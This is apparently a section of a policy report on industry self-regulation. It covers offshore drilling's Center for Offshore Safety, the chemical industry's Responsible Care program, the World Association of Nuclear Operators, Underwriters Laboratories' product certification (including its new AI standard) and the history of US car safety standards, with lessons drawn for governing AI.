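Companies outside American nuclear power have also tried to police themselves after disasters, and their results help show whether INPO's method works elsewhere. Chemical companies adopted a code of conduct after the 1984 Bhopal leak, the world's nuclear operators formed an association after Chernobyl, and oil companies set up a safety center after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. The chemical program offers the best data because most chemical companies did not join, so researchers could compare members with non-members.

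### Offshore drilling

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers. President Obama then appointed a commission on the oil spill. That August, while the commission was considering an institute modeled on INPO, Claims Journal interviewed Michael Morris, chairman of a utility with dozens of power plants. Morris said he always knew what was happening at the company's two nuclear reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units. He thought INPO worked because it involved chief executives personally.

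*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report, argued that oil companies had much the same reason to police one another as the utilities had in 1979, because one company's blowout had hurt them all. They could also easily afford an institute. The government had more leverage over drillers than over reactor operators, because the oil under the outer continental shelf is public property. Safety also had room to improve, since from 2004 to 2009 offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

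The commission wanted the new institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which was the industry's main lobbying group and also wrote many of its technical standards. Industry officials told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already meet. The Interior Department had long adopted API standards as federal rules, so weaknesses in those standards carried over into regulation. When the Macondo well failed, there were no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well or on the pressure test meant to show that it was sealed.

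API had also spent years opposing a rule that would have required every company to show it had a complete safety management system. Many Gulf operators already worked that way in the North Sea. The commission's staff thought a safety institute should audit companies and be able to reward and punish them. They also thought no lobbying group should run it (Insurance Journal, 2010).

Even an independent institute was meant to supplement government regulation, and the commission gave two examples of what can happen when self-policing replaces regulation. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program, which the agency's chairman abandoned in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities had persuaded the government to rely on their voluntary plan for storing coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released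 more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, was a member of INPO, but INPO inspected only its reactors.

The commission warned against copying INPO wholesale because drilling differs from nuclear power in several ways. Oil & Gas Journal listed the main ones:

- Drilling is a more fragmented industry.
- Rigs move from place to place, while reactors stay put.
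- Drilling technology is more varied.
- Oil companies have more proprietary information to protect from competitors.
- Agreements among competitors could break antitrust law. Scientific American's *Safety First* noted that the industry might need an exemption.

Several companies split the work on the Macondo well. BP was in charge, Halliburton supplied the cement, and Transocean ran the rig and employed nine of the 11 workers who died. An institute that inspected only oil companies such as BP would have missed many of the people whose mistakes caused the blowout.

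The American Petroleum Institute (API) told National Geographic (2011) that it was already developing a deepwater safety program based on the best practices of the nuclear and chemical industries. The result was the Center for Offshore Safety, which API (2020) says the industry formed in 2011 "to help improve the safety performance" of its members. The industry thus adopted the commission's idea of a safety body, but API created the center and kept it within its own organization, despite the commission's main condition that the body be independent of API.

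Five years later the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, repeated the call for an independent body. Their report, *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, suggested separating the center from API and, according to WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further*, requiring every organization that works offshore to join. The center's director replied that the center already ran several of the recommended programs and shared its technology and practices with non-members. "We'd love for everybody to be a member," the director said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016). INPO, by contrast, had every nuclear operator as a member.

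By 2023 drilling in the Gulf had become safer. According to Claims Journal (2023), the National Academies gave some of the credit to the center, along with new technology and a new federal agency for offshore safety. The government had also started requiring safety management systems, so it is hard to say how much the center contributed. Safety+Health reported that the Academies found "little evidence" that companies were working together to improve safety culture, even though the commission had wanted an institute for that purpose. Federal inspectors still had little power over contractors, who make up 80 percent of the workers on rigs.

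### Responsible Care

The oil spill commission also praised the chemical industry's program, Responsible Care, because executives of leading firms pressed laggards at industry meetings. The program began in Canada in 1985, a few months after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989 and required all its members to take part. The industry badly needed a better reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

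Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes did not specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company might satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside verification and had never expelled a member for falling short.

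King and Lenox tested whether this gentle approach reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. They scored each plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction, and combined the scores to rate each company.

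Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to join. After joining, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members, though the gap was only about a tenth of a standard deviation of companies' yearly improvement. After the program began, non-members cut their total emissions faster than before, by about 11 percentage points a year, while members' pace barely changed. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn activists' and regulators' attention to the companies that stayed out.

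A stricter test compared each company's performance before and after it joined or left the program. It showed no statistically significant effect, but few companies changed status during the period, so the test could easily have missed one. The evidence that members did no better than non-members is therefore stronger than the evidence that the program made members worse.

Companies chose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with nonmembers. If those with the hardest plants to clean up joined to get help, members would look worse than nonmembers even if the program was helping them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining would cost Dow less because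 it would have to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joined, its plant in Louisiana would enter the program too, and any change there would be more likely to be due to the program.

In an early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution per employee, and by some calculations it increased toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. In the final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants, the estimated increase in toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9 percent. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset about four years of progress. The method assumes that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey does not spread to Louisiana. That is doubtful for a company like Dow, but such a spread would probably make the program look better than it was, so it does not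 easily explain the bad result.

### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a much more encouraging result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001. It counts accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. Member plants had 1.59 of these a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members tended to run more hazardous plants, so the researchers again looked for a reason to join that was unrelated to accident risk. The law was forcing some companies to cut certain air pollutants whether they joined or not, which made membership cheaper for them.

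With this adjustment, they estimated that the program prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent. Accidents involving leaks, fires, explosions, or breaches of safety rules related to the program's codes fell by 5.75 per 100 plants, or about 86 percent.

The program may well have prevented some accidents, but these figures are too uncertain to show how many. The second group of accidents is part of the first, so the program can't have prevented more of them than of all accidents combined. The main estimate also implies that, without the program, member plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-member plants. If the program did nothing, chance could still produce an estimate this large up to one time in ten. Matching member plants with similar plants outside the program gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100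 plants.

A program could plausibly reduce accidents while failing on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that accidents cost a company money in liability and insurance, and that managers can prevent some of them cheaply by paying more attention. Workers also have an interest in helping. Cutting emissions, however, often requires expensive new equipment, and the company might get nothing in return if the law doesn't restrict the chemicals involved. On this account, Responsible Care reminded executives to do things that were already in their companies' interest. INPO had the same advantage, since emergency shutdowns are expensive.

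The program may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to other companies after a major crisis in the industry, and that this harm decreased once the industry formed its self-regulatory body. This was good for members, but a company that suffers less from its rivals' accidents also has less reason to care how they run their plants.

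### Adding outside inspectors

King and Lenox thought self-regulation might need "informed outsiders" to impose penalties. The American Chemistry Council announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify its members. The system started in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on members' emissions. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions with the change at other chemical plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach to study accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect.

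Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado suggest some reasons in an early draft (2013). Auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not require its emissions to fall. Members had also been able to volunteer for a milder form of peer review since 1996, so for some of them the change was smaller than it sounds. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the program's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things and members had less room to stand out.

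These studies do not settle whether outside enforcement works, because the outside auditors were assigned to check paperwork and procedures, and the association still controlled the penalty.

### The world's nuclear operators

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is the organization most similar to INPO, covering the same technology and using many of the same methods. Operators founded it in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, with regional centers in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. It conducted its first peer review in 1992 at Paks in Hungary, according to its timeline (WANO, 2019).

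By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, WANO had reviewed every nuclear power station in the world at least once. But it could not get all its members to take part fully. In slides from that year, WANO's George Felgate reported that 21 stations had missed the target of one review every six years, and some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. The operators of about 30 reactors did not report incidents there to other members. Of the most important events in 2010, 62 percent were directly related to lessons WANO had already collected.

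WANO's reviews also focused on how people operated a plant and largely left out its design. At Fukushima, a tsunami overwhelmed the plant's defenses and knocked out its emergency power. Such a review would not normally have covered whether the plant could withstand a tsunami of that size.

WANO set up a commission the following month, and its members unanimously approved the commission's recommendations in October. Kearney (2011), in *WANO expands scope of activities*, reports that reviews would now take place every four years and cover design upgrades, and that noncompliant members would face sanctions. Felgate's *Post Fukushima WANO* lists better credibility and transparency among the commission's other aims. According to NucNet's *WANO calls on nuclear industry to build on post-Fukushima safety progress*, WANO later said that it and its members had completed 12 safety projects across more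 than 460 plants. The need for these reforms shows how much WANO had depended on goodwill. No international regulator can close a reactor, so a national authority has to act if an operator ignores WANO's advice.

### What the copies kept and what they lacked

The organizations modeled on INPO mostly kept the parts that companies find easy to accept. They brought people from different firms together and spread good practice, and in chemicals and nuclear power they put some peer pressure on laggards. They were much less able to make a reluctant company change.

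INPO could do this partly because a company that left risked losing its insurance. Its members' insurer, NEIL, requires them to stay active in INPO or show that they have arranged equivalent oversight. When the oil spill commission looked into it, no company had tried the second option, and the commission thought NEIL's board would quickly discuss canceling the insurance of any company that left INPO. By contrast, a chemical company that left Responsible Care lost its membership in a trade association, and an oil company could keep drilling without joining the Center for Offshore Safety.

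The other source of pressure was the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says that effective programs rely on the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaigners to discipline their members. They also need impartial checks and a way to revise their rules. Responsible Care faced such a threat in its early years but still failed to cut its members' pollution, so a general fear of new laws may not be enough. Nuclear operators faced a more specific threat, because the NRC could shut down a particular plant.

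INPO also had an easier job. In 2010 it dealt with 26 utilities that used similar machines and, for much of its history, barely competed. The chemical industry had about 1,500 companies making very different products. These differences make it hard to know whether a stronger penalty would have made the other programs work, or whether they had too many dissimilar members for any version of INPO to succeed. Anyone copying INPO, in AI or any other industry, would need to solve both problems.

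## How did fire insurers come to decide which electrical products were safe?

In the nineteenth century, New England mill owners began to insure one another against fire, much as nuclear operators later did against accidents through NEIL. The mill mutuals eventually required automatic sprinklers. In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) traces the Factory Mutual System to 1835 and describes it as a private regulator with its own inspectors and hundreds of engineers and technicians. Because the mill mutuals were producers acting as insurers, they are a precedent for INPO as much as for outside insurance.

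Boiler insurers were outsiders in that they did not run the factories whose boilers they covered. But they had to pay if a boiler burst, so they sent inspectors to look for faults beforehand. These inspections also countered moral hazard, since an owner who neglected his boiler could expect the insurer to notice.

Electrical goods were harder to handle this way. An insurer could inspect a mill or a boiler, but it couldn't examine every lamp, switch and wire in every building it covered, so somebody had to test each type of product before it went on sale.

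### A laboratory above a fire station

The problem became urgent at Chicago's 1893 world's fair, where the Palace of Electricity had untried wiring close to walls of plaster and jute. The fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. They sent for William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected for Boston's fire insurers. Merrill had already urged his employers to test electrical equipment before its release to the public, but they had refused. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorized history of Underwriters Laboratories, his inspections helped persuade the insurers to cover the fair. The fair had no major electrical fire.

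Manufacturers who had met Merrill there began asking him how to confirm that their products were safe. In 1894 he opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire patrol station with $350 worth of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' groups, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Some electrical manufacturers also backed him, so the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had ties to producers from the start.

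Merrill ran his first official test on March 24, 1894, on a type of asbestos paper. He found that it was fireproof but could not be considered an insulating material. UL and other fire experts later helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos saved many people from fires but killed others who breathed it in. Fire insurers paid UL to look for fire risks and bore none of the costs of lung disease.

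### How a voluntary label became hard to avoid

UL's method starts with a written standard. UL issued its first in 1903, for tin-clad fire doors, and a century later had published more than 880, according to IAEI Magazine's *A Century of Safety Standards*. Cheit, who interviewed UL's engineers in the 1980s, found that they often wrote a standard because a manufacturer had brought in something new. They drafted provisional requirements, borrowing from standards for similar products, and refined them as they tested more examples. They guessed when they had no data. For example, they tested the glass door of a woodstove by swinging a two-inch steel ball into it, which one engineer said "seemed about right" to imitate a jab from a poker.

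The manufacturer then submitted samples and paid for a test. UL's engineers burned, corroded or dropped products to find the point at which they failed. In 1916 a test took a month on average, and about half of the products passed. UL prided itself on not advising manufacturers whose products failed, but they could read the standard, fix the fault and pay for another test.

UL sent favorable results to insurers, and in 1906 it began issuing labels for individual products. Between 1915 and 1923 it went from issuing 50 million labels a year to 50 million a month.

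A good sample doesn't prove that the factory will keep making the product the same way, so UL also inspects factories. Its inspectors once tested every section of fire hose. By the 1980s most manufacturers could expect about four visits a year.

No law gave UL the power to demand any of this, but many cities wrote its standards into their building codes. Large retailers such as J. C. Penney put private safety standards into their purchase orders, and some insurers charged manufacturers more for liability cover if they used a different laboratory. People in the business told Cheit that nobody could sell an electrical appliance in the United States without UL's approval. UL wrote the standards and did most of the checking, while building inspectors, retailers and insurers penalized those who ignored them.

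Once shops and building inspectors expected the label, a manufacturer without it lost sales, much as it would have if its appliances had the wrong plug. The label therefore gave holdouts an incentive to comply, which according to Abbott and Snidal safety norms usually lack.

### Who paid for the tests

At first the insurers paid much of the cost. In 1895 Merrill's staff ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. In 1917 UL separated its finances from those of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, and concentrated on testing products for manufacturers, who paid fees. The insurers worried that manufacturers would drag them into lawsuits over UL's decisions, and Merrill did not want people to think that UL served the insurers' agenda. The insurers kept some influence through a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, who chaired UL's board from 1921 to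 1938. UL became a legally independent nonprofit in 1936.

The change removed one conflict of interest but created another, since UL now depended on the companies whose products it judged. The National Commission on Product Safety, which President Johnson had appointed in 1968, raised this problem in 1970. Its summary, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970), said independent laboratories gave consumers "substantial" protection but called their programs "theoretically flawed" because even a nonprofit laboratory needed manufacturers' goodwill.

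The commission was harsher about industry self-regulation in general, which it called "patently inadequate". Trade associations and standards groups usually worked by consensus, so the least responsible companies could hold back the rest. The commission reported that incidents involving consumer products injured 20 million Americans in their homes each year and killed 30,000. Its chairman, Arnold Elkind, estimated that the commission's proposed law would prevent about 15 percent of these injuries and deaths. According to *Governing Safety*, a historical study of the commission's hearings, UL was among the organizations that defended self-regulation there. Congress sided with the critics and in 1972 created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency.

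The new agency, the CPSC, still relied on UL. The 1970 commission had found unreasonable hazards in some color televisions, and the CPSC later chose UL to develop a mandatory safety standard for television sets. After 7,000 hours of engineering work, UL concluded that the standard was unnecessary. UL may have been right, but it was deciding whether the government should regulate products that UL was paid to certify.

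UL could resist pressure from its customers, the companies whose products it inspected, because they paid whether or not their products passed and had no real alternative in many product areas. This lack of competition, which usually leaves customers badly served, let UL demand safety measures that the companies might not have chosen. It also let UL spend money on research without worrying that rival laboratories would use the results to undercut it.

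That protection has weakened. From the 1970s on, UL faced more competition and trained its engineers to be more responsive to manufacturers. It added its first sales force in the late 1980s. *That UL safety logo is a lot more complicated than it looks* explains that the testing business, now called UL Solutions, operates for profit under a nonprofit parent. UL Solutions became a listed company in 2024. Shareholders benefit when more manufacturers buy tests, which could tempt the company to make the tests easier to pass, but shareholders would also suffer if the label lost its credibility. It is too soon to tell from accident figures whether the listing has made any difference.

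### Woodstoves

Cheit tested the common belief that private safety standards are weaker than public ones. He studied four hazards for which a private body and a federal agency had each written a standard. He chose private bodies with good reputations and excluded trade associations, so his results show private standards at their best.

Public standards were generally stricter and sometimes excessive, but private ones were not always lax. Private bodies, where engineers had the most influence, tended to start early and keep revising their standards. Government agencies, where lawyers played a leading role, tended to act once, often after a disaster. The National Fire Protection Association, a private group, had a grain elevator standard more than 50 years before the federal workplace safety agency considered writing one. But the private standard did little about the dust that fuels explosions,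 because the industry did not want rules on it. The agency took almost ten years to produce its own standard, which Cheit thought filled that gap.

He compared the woodstove standards of UL and the CPSC. Stoves were becoming popular in the 1970s, and many owners put them too close to a wall. UL had been certifying stoves for more than 25 years. Its most important tests measured how hot the surrounding walls became and so established how far from a wall the stove had to stand.

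In 1977 Adam Paul Banner, a retired chemist who sold stoves, complained to the CPSC and others that many stoves lacked this information. The agency took almost two years to agree to act, and its rule covered only warning labels and instructions. The CPSC did not have the money or expertise to develop its own test for safe distances, so it accepted UL's.

Companies complied with the voluntary standard more often than with the law. When the CPSC published its proposal in November 1980, laboratories had certified about 80 percent of new stoves to UL's standard, up from roughly 10 percent in 1978. At most about 70 percent of stoves later complied with the federal rule, and the share may have been well below 50 percent. The agency had trouble reaching the small family businesses that made many of the stoves, and its rule was vague. Some companies stamped the required warning into an aluminum plate,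 where it was almost impossible to read.

UL's victory was less clear than these figures suggest. Cheit considered the CPSC close to the worst example of a federal regulator, so UL was being compared with a weak one. The CPSC's proposal also prompted UL to improve its labels and may have encouraged more manufacturers to seek certification. UL had only 28 percent of the woodstove market. Other laboratories also certified stoves to UL's standard, and some were much less demanding, which suggests that competition between laboratories can weaken a norm even when they all use the same standard.

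Neither standard dealt with the main danger. About 60 percent of woodstove fires involved creosote, a flammable residue that builds up in the chimney. UL tested stoves with very dry wood and hot fires, which produce little creosote. UL's engineers said they had no way to test for it, but another laboratory was already doing so for clients who wanted advice. One UL engineer admitted that UL would test for creosote if the industry asked and paid. The CPSC avoided the issue because it wanted a simple rule it could defend in court.

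Cheit's findings on stoves are better evidence about UL's independence than the commission's theoretical objection. He found no sign that UL passed bad stoves to please their makers. But the industry's money influenced which hazards UL studied, and a stove could pass every test even though UL had not examined the most common cause of fires.

### Federal Pacific

UL's system also depends on manufacturers being honest about what they submit. A circuit breaker should trip, cutting off the current, before the wires in an overloaded circuit get hot enough to start a fire. Federal Pacific Electric sold breakers for American homes under the name Stab-Lok, with UL's approval. Reliance Electric, a subsidiary of Exxon, bought the company in 1979. In June 1980 Reliance told the CPSC that many of the breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements. The agency's own tests confirmed that the breakers failed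 some of UL's checks on when a breaker should trip.

According to a financial filing quoted in InspectAPedia's *FPE Fraud SEC Report*, UL listings for Federal Pacific's products were obtained for many years through "improper and deceptive practices". The passage described litigation involving Reliance, which had an interest in blaming Federal Pacific's previous owners. But a New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific had violated the state's consumer fraud law by cheating in tests to obtain UL's approval, according to *New Jersey finds Federal Pacific (FPE) Guilty of Consumer Fraud* (2005), a report from the home inspectors' society ASHI.

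If the practices did go on for years, UL's tests and factory visits failed to stop them. The CPSC learned of the problem from the company's new owner. UL's mistake was more serious because builders, local inspectors and insurers all relied on its label, and few of them would have tested a breaker themselves.

The government did not resolve the matter either. When the CPSC (1983) closed its investigation in March 1983, it estimated that finding out whether the breakers endangered the public would cost several million dollars. Its budget that year was $34 million, and it had other known hazards to deal with. Reliance argued that the breakers tripped at most levels of overload and that the remaining currents were too weak to overheat household wiring. The agency did not have enough data to accept or reject this argument, and in 2011 it added a note warning that it had never decided whether the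 breakers were safe. The evidence of cheating is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how many fires, if any, it caused.

### A label for AI products

UL Solutions now certifies products that contain AI. Its framework, UL 3115, came out on October 31, 2025, and covers AI-based products before and during deployment. UL Solutions says the framework assesses qualities including robustness, reliability, privacy, security and freedom from bias. Like the provisional standards that Cheit described, UL 3115 is meant for new products that established standards do not yet cover. Products that meet its requirements may carry the UL Mark, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *UL Solutions Unveils New Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*. The first certificates went to products that manage energy, power and cooling, according to Panel Builder US's *UL Solutions Issues First Certifications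 Under AI Safety Testing Service*.

In an interview with Robert Slone, UL Solutions explained that it currently provides its AI services entirely by reviewing documents. Customers submit descriptions of how they built their systems, and nobody carries out physical tests as UL does with a toaster. The company emphasizes continued monitoring and recertification because AI systems can change after they go on sale. That addresses the same problem as UL's factory visits, but a document review depends even more on the manufacturer's honesty than the tests that Federal Pacific cheated on. Buyers who know the UL Mark from electrical goods may assume that engineers have tried to make an AI product fail.

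## What made American carmakers adopt safety standards?

Shops and building inspectors made UL's label hard for manufacturers to avoid. American carmakers felt no such pressure in the 1950s, although about 38,000 people a year died on the roads. Ford and Volvo both tried building safer cars in the hope that their rivals would follow, which is what Anthropic's chief executive means by a race to the top.

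### Ford's 1956 campaign

In September 1955 Ford introduced its 1956 models with what it called "Lifeguard Design". Every car had stronger door latches, a rearview mirror less likely to scatter glass, and a steering wheel that would collapse slowly under a driver's chest. Buyers could pay extra for seat belts and padding. Ford promoted safety on a larger scale than any carmaker had before. It set aside a third of its $22 million advertising budget for safety, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan 1979), a history written for the US transport department.

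Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, believed that carmakers had a duty to reduce injuries and warned his colleagues that the government would step in if they didn't. He also needed something to advertise, because Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its own.

Rivals responded quickly. Chrysler had announced in April 1955 that its dealers would install seat belts for customers who wanted them. General Motors (GM), which sold half the country's cars, had said it would not offer belts at all, but by late fall it had copied Ford's offer without making sure that the belts worked. Early in 1956 Consumers Union tested 39 brands of belts and rejected 26, including belts that GM offered on Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

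Ford soon gave up. Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales around the end of 1955, and in late January Ford's top managers ordered a return to advertising speed and style. By late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader later wrote that GM executives had pressed Ford to stop, because talk of collisions took the romance out of driving. Many in the industry drew the lesson that "Safety doesn't sell", according to a museum's note on one of the advertisements, The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

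The sales figures don't support that lesson. Ford sold 25.5 percent fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but the whole industry sold 26.6 percent fewer, and Ford's market share rose slightly. About 45 percent of Ford's customers ordered the padding. Ford said one in seven ordered belts, though another count was 11 percent. By comparison, only 4 percent had ordered power steering in its first year. McNamara told Congress that demand for belts had far exceeded the company's expectations and that Ford couldn't keep its dealers supplied.

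Safety therefore did Ford no obvious harm, but that doesn't show it could win customers from Chevrolet. Ronan also overstates how many deaths the retreat caused. He blames the ten-year delay in adopting belts for 200,000 deaths, using Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 lives a year. That estimate makes sense only if people wear the belts. The carmaker Nash put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them.

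Ford also failed to get the industry to agree on a common rule. GM, the largest member of the Automobile Manufacturers Association, was the least willing. In 1955 the association set up a committee on seat belts under GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot. It concluded that belts "are not essential for safe driving" and that engineers could not ethically recommend them until they knew more. Its evidence included an experiment in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage with window-washers' belts and dropped the cage. Ford and Chrysler rejected the findings, and the association never published them. But it did help stop the American Standards Association from writing a belt standard when dozens of new manufacturers were entering the belt market.

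### Volvo opens its patent

Nils Bohlin designed ejection seats for the Swedish aircraft maker Saab before Volvo hired him in 1958 to improve its seat belts. The diagonal belts then in use put the buckle against the ribcage, where it could injure internal organs. Bohlin's three-point belt crossed both the chest and the hips, and a driver could fasten it with one hand. Volvo says it fitted the belt as standard in the front seats of its Nordic cars from 1959 and immediately let every other carmaker use the patent.

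Letting other carmakers use its three-point seat belt patent probably cost Volvo less than the usual account suggests. Another type of three-point belt already existed, and the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* reports that the office was unsure whether Bohlin's design was new enough to patent. Rivals might have found a way around the patent.

Seat belts spread fast in Sweden. More than three-quarters of new cars there had belts of some kind by 1961, according to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, although many of those cars would have been Volvos. Most carmakers elsewhere waited. Volvo's open patent let them copy its belt for free but gave them no new reason to want it. West Germany required belts in new cars only from 1974, and about 60 percent of people wore them until the government introduced a fine in 1984, after which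 the figure rose above 90 percent. Volvo brought its belt to the United States in 1963, but three-point belts did not become common in American cars until the 1970s.

### Where the knowledge came from

Ford's engineers had learned much from people who did not make cars. Hugh DeHaven became interested in why some people survive falls from great heights, and in 1940 he started a program at Cornell University to study injuries in plane crashes. He came to think of passengers as fragile cargo that needed proper packaging, including a belt to hold them in place. The Air Force began research with rocket sleds in 1947 and found that a person in a belt and harness could withstand a force of 4,870 pounds without injury. It later put Colonel John Stapp in charge of a program on car crashes, which were sending more of its people to Air Force hospitals than anything else.

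In 1949 Sergeant Elmer Paul of the Indiana State Police began having officers record exactly how people had died in crashes they might have survived. DeHaven saw a pattern in Paul's data and extended the work to nonfatal injuries. For sixty days, patrolmen and doctors in parts of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina filled out detailed forms on every wreck. Cornell's report, published in December 1954, showed that being thrown from the car more than doubled the risk of a significant injury, though most people at the time believed it was safer to be thrown clear. The report recommended better door latches and seat belts, and Ford offered both the following year.

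The researchers could discover this without building cars because the police and hospitals could give them access to the wrecks and injured people they needed. Carmakers could add other kinds of evidence. Ford, for example, ran its own crash tests. It also compared 81 cars with belts to 81 similar cars without them and found about 60 percent fewer injuries with belts.

The Cornell researchers were not entirely independent. The insurer Liberty Mutual and a belt manufacturer had asked Cornell to study car crashes in 1951, and the armed forces were the project's main sponsor. In 1955 Ford offered a large donation. John Moore, the project's director, refused to take money from a single carmaker because it might make the results look biased, so Ford's safety engineer arranged for him to approach Chrysler and GM. Chrysler agreed to match Ford's grant, but GM refused. From 1955 to 1957 Ford and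 Chrysler gave $600,000, half of the project's budget. Despite this caution, Moore introduced Ford's new models on a television special that Ford sponsored.

William Haddon, a physician, generalized this work. He treated injury as a public health problem in which energy reaches the body in amounts it cannot withstand. Engineers could therefore reduce the harm even when they couldn't prevent the crash, by spreading the energy out or keeping it away from the person. GM had argued that safety meant preventing accidents, which was a job for drivers, the police and road builders. Under Haddon's approach, the car's design mattered no matter who caused the crash. He later led the insurers' institute that rates cars.

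### How Congress came to act

Doctors first tried to persuade carmakers. In June 1954 the American Medical Association asked them to consider putting seat belts in every car, and several other medical groups made similar appeals. By November 1955 an association delegate was proposing that the president seek federal standards instead. By the end of that year, bills to require belts had reached the Senate and several state legislatures, but Congress took more than a decade to set standards for all new cars.

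The change began with a 1964 law that required cars bought by the government to meet safety standards, which gave carmakers a reason to develop safety equipment for a large customer. The following year Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed carmakers for designs that injured people and singled out GM's Chevrolet Corvair. GM had private detectives investigate Nader. When this became public, the company's president apologized at a Senate hearing in March 1966. The scandal made Nader famous and made it much harder for carmakers to oppose a safety law outright, so they began to bargain over its terms.

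The case for seat belts and better door latches had been strong since 1955. The main change by 1966 was political, and GM's blunder contributed to it. It is hard to say how long Congress would have waited otherwise.

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously. The law professor Jerry Mashaw and the lawyer David Harfst, who have followed the act's history for decades, explain in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that it created a federal agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to set safety standards for all new vehicles. The standards had to be practicable, objective and necessary for safety, and cost was to be secondary. Congress expected the agency to make companies develop equipment they would not have developed on their own, a policy known as technology forcing. Almost as an afterthought, it also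 let the agency oversee recalls of defective cars.

The first standards took effect on January 1, 1968. They required seat belts, stronger door locks, and steering columns that absorb the force of a driver's chest, among other things. Few of these ideas were new to carmakers. The door lock standard, for example, incorporated rules that their engineers had already written for the industry. The government's main contribution was to make the rules apply to all carmakers.

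### From standards to recalls

NHTSA often lost in court when it tried to go further. Companies could challenge a standard before it took effect, and Mashaw and Harfst count six losses for the agency in ten such cases between 1968 and 1978. Two of these losses involved its most ambitious rules, on antilock brakes and on restraints that work without any action by the driver, such as airbags. Judges wanted evidence from real roads that a device was practicable, which was hard to get because the agency was trying to require devices that few cars yet had.

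In the restraint case, the court struck down most of the rule but left in place the provision on ignition interlocks, which stopped a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. Manufacturers put interlocks in 1974 models, and furious drivers complained to Congress. Safety advocates estimated that the device could save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned it, along with any belt warning that buzzed for more than eight seconds.

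Recalls were much easier to impose than new standards, because courts let NHTSA order one by showing that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times, even if nobody had been hurt. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980. Mashaw and Harfst doubt that this did much good, since a federal survey in 2008 attributed only 2.4 percent of crashes to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those to poor maintenance. They do cite one statistical study suggesting that a recall reduces accidents involving the recalled model by about 10 percent. Even so, a recall usually restores a car to its intended design, while a new standard can improve the design of every car.

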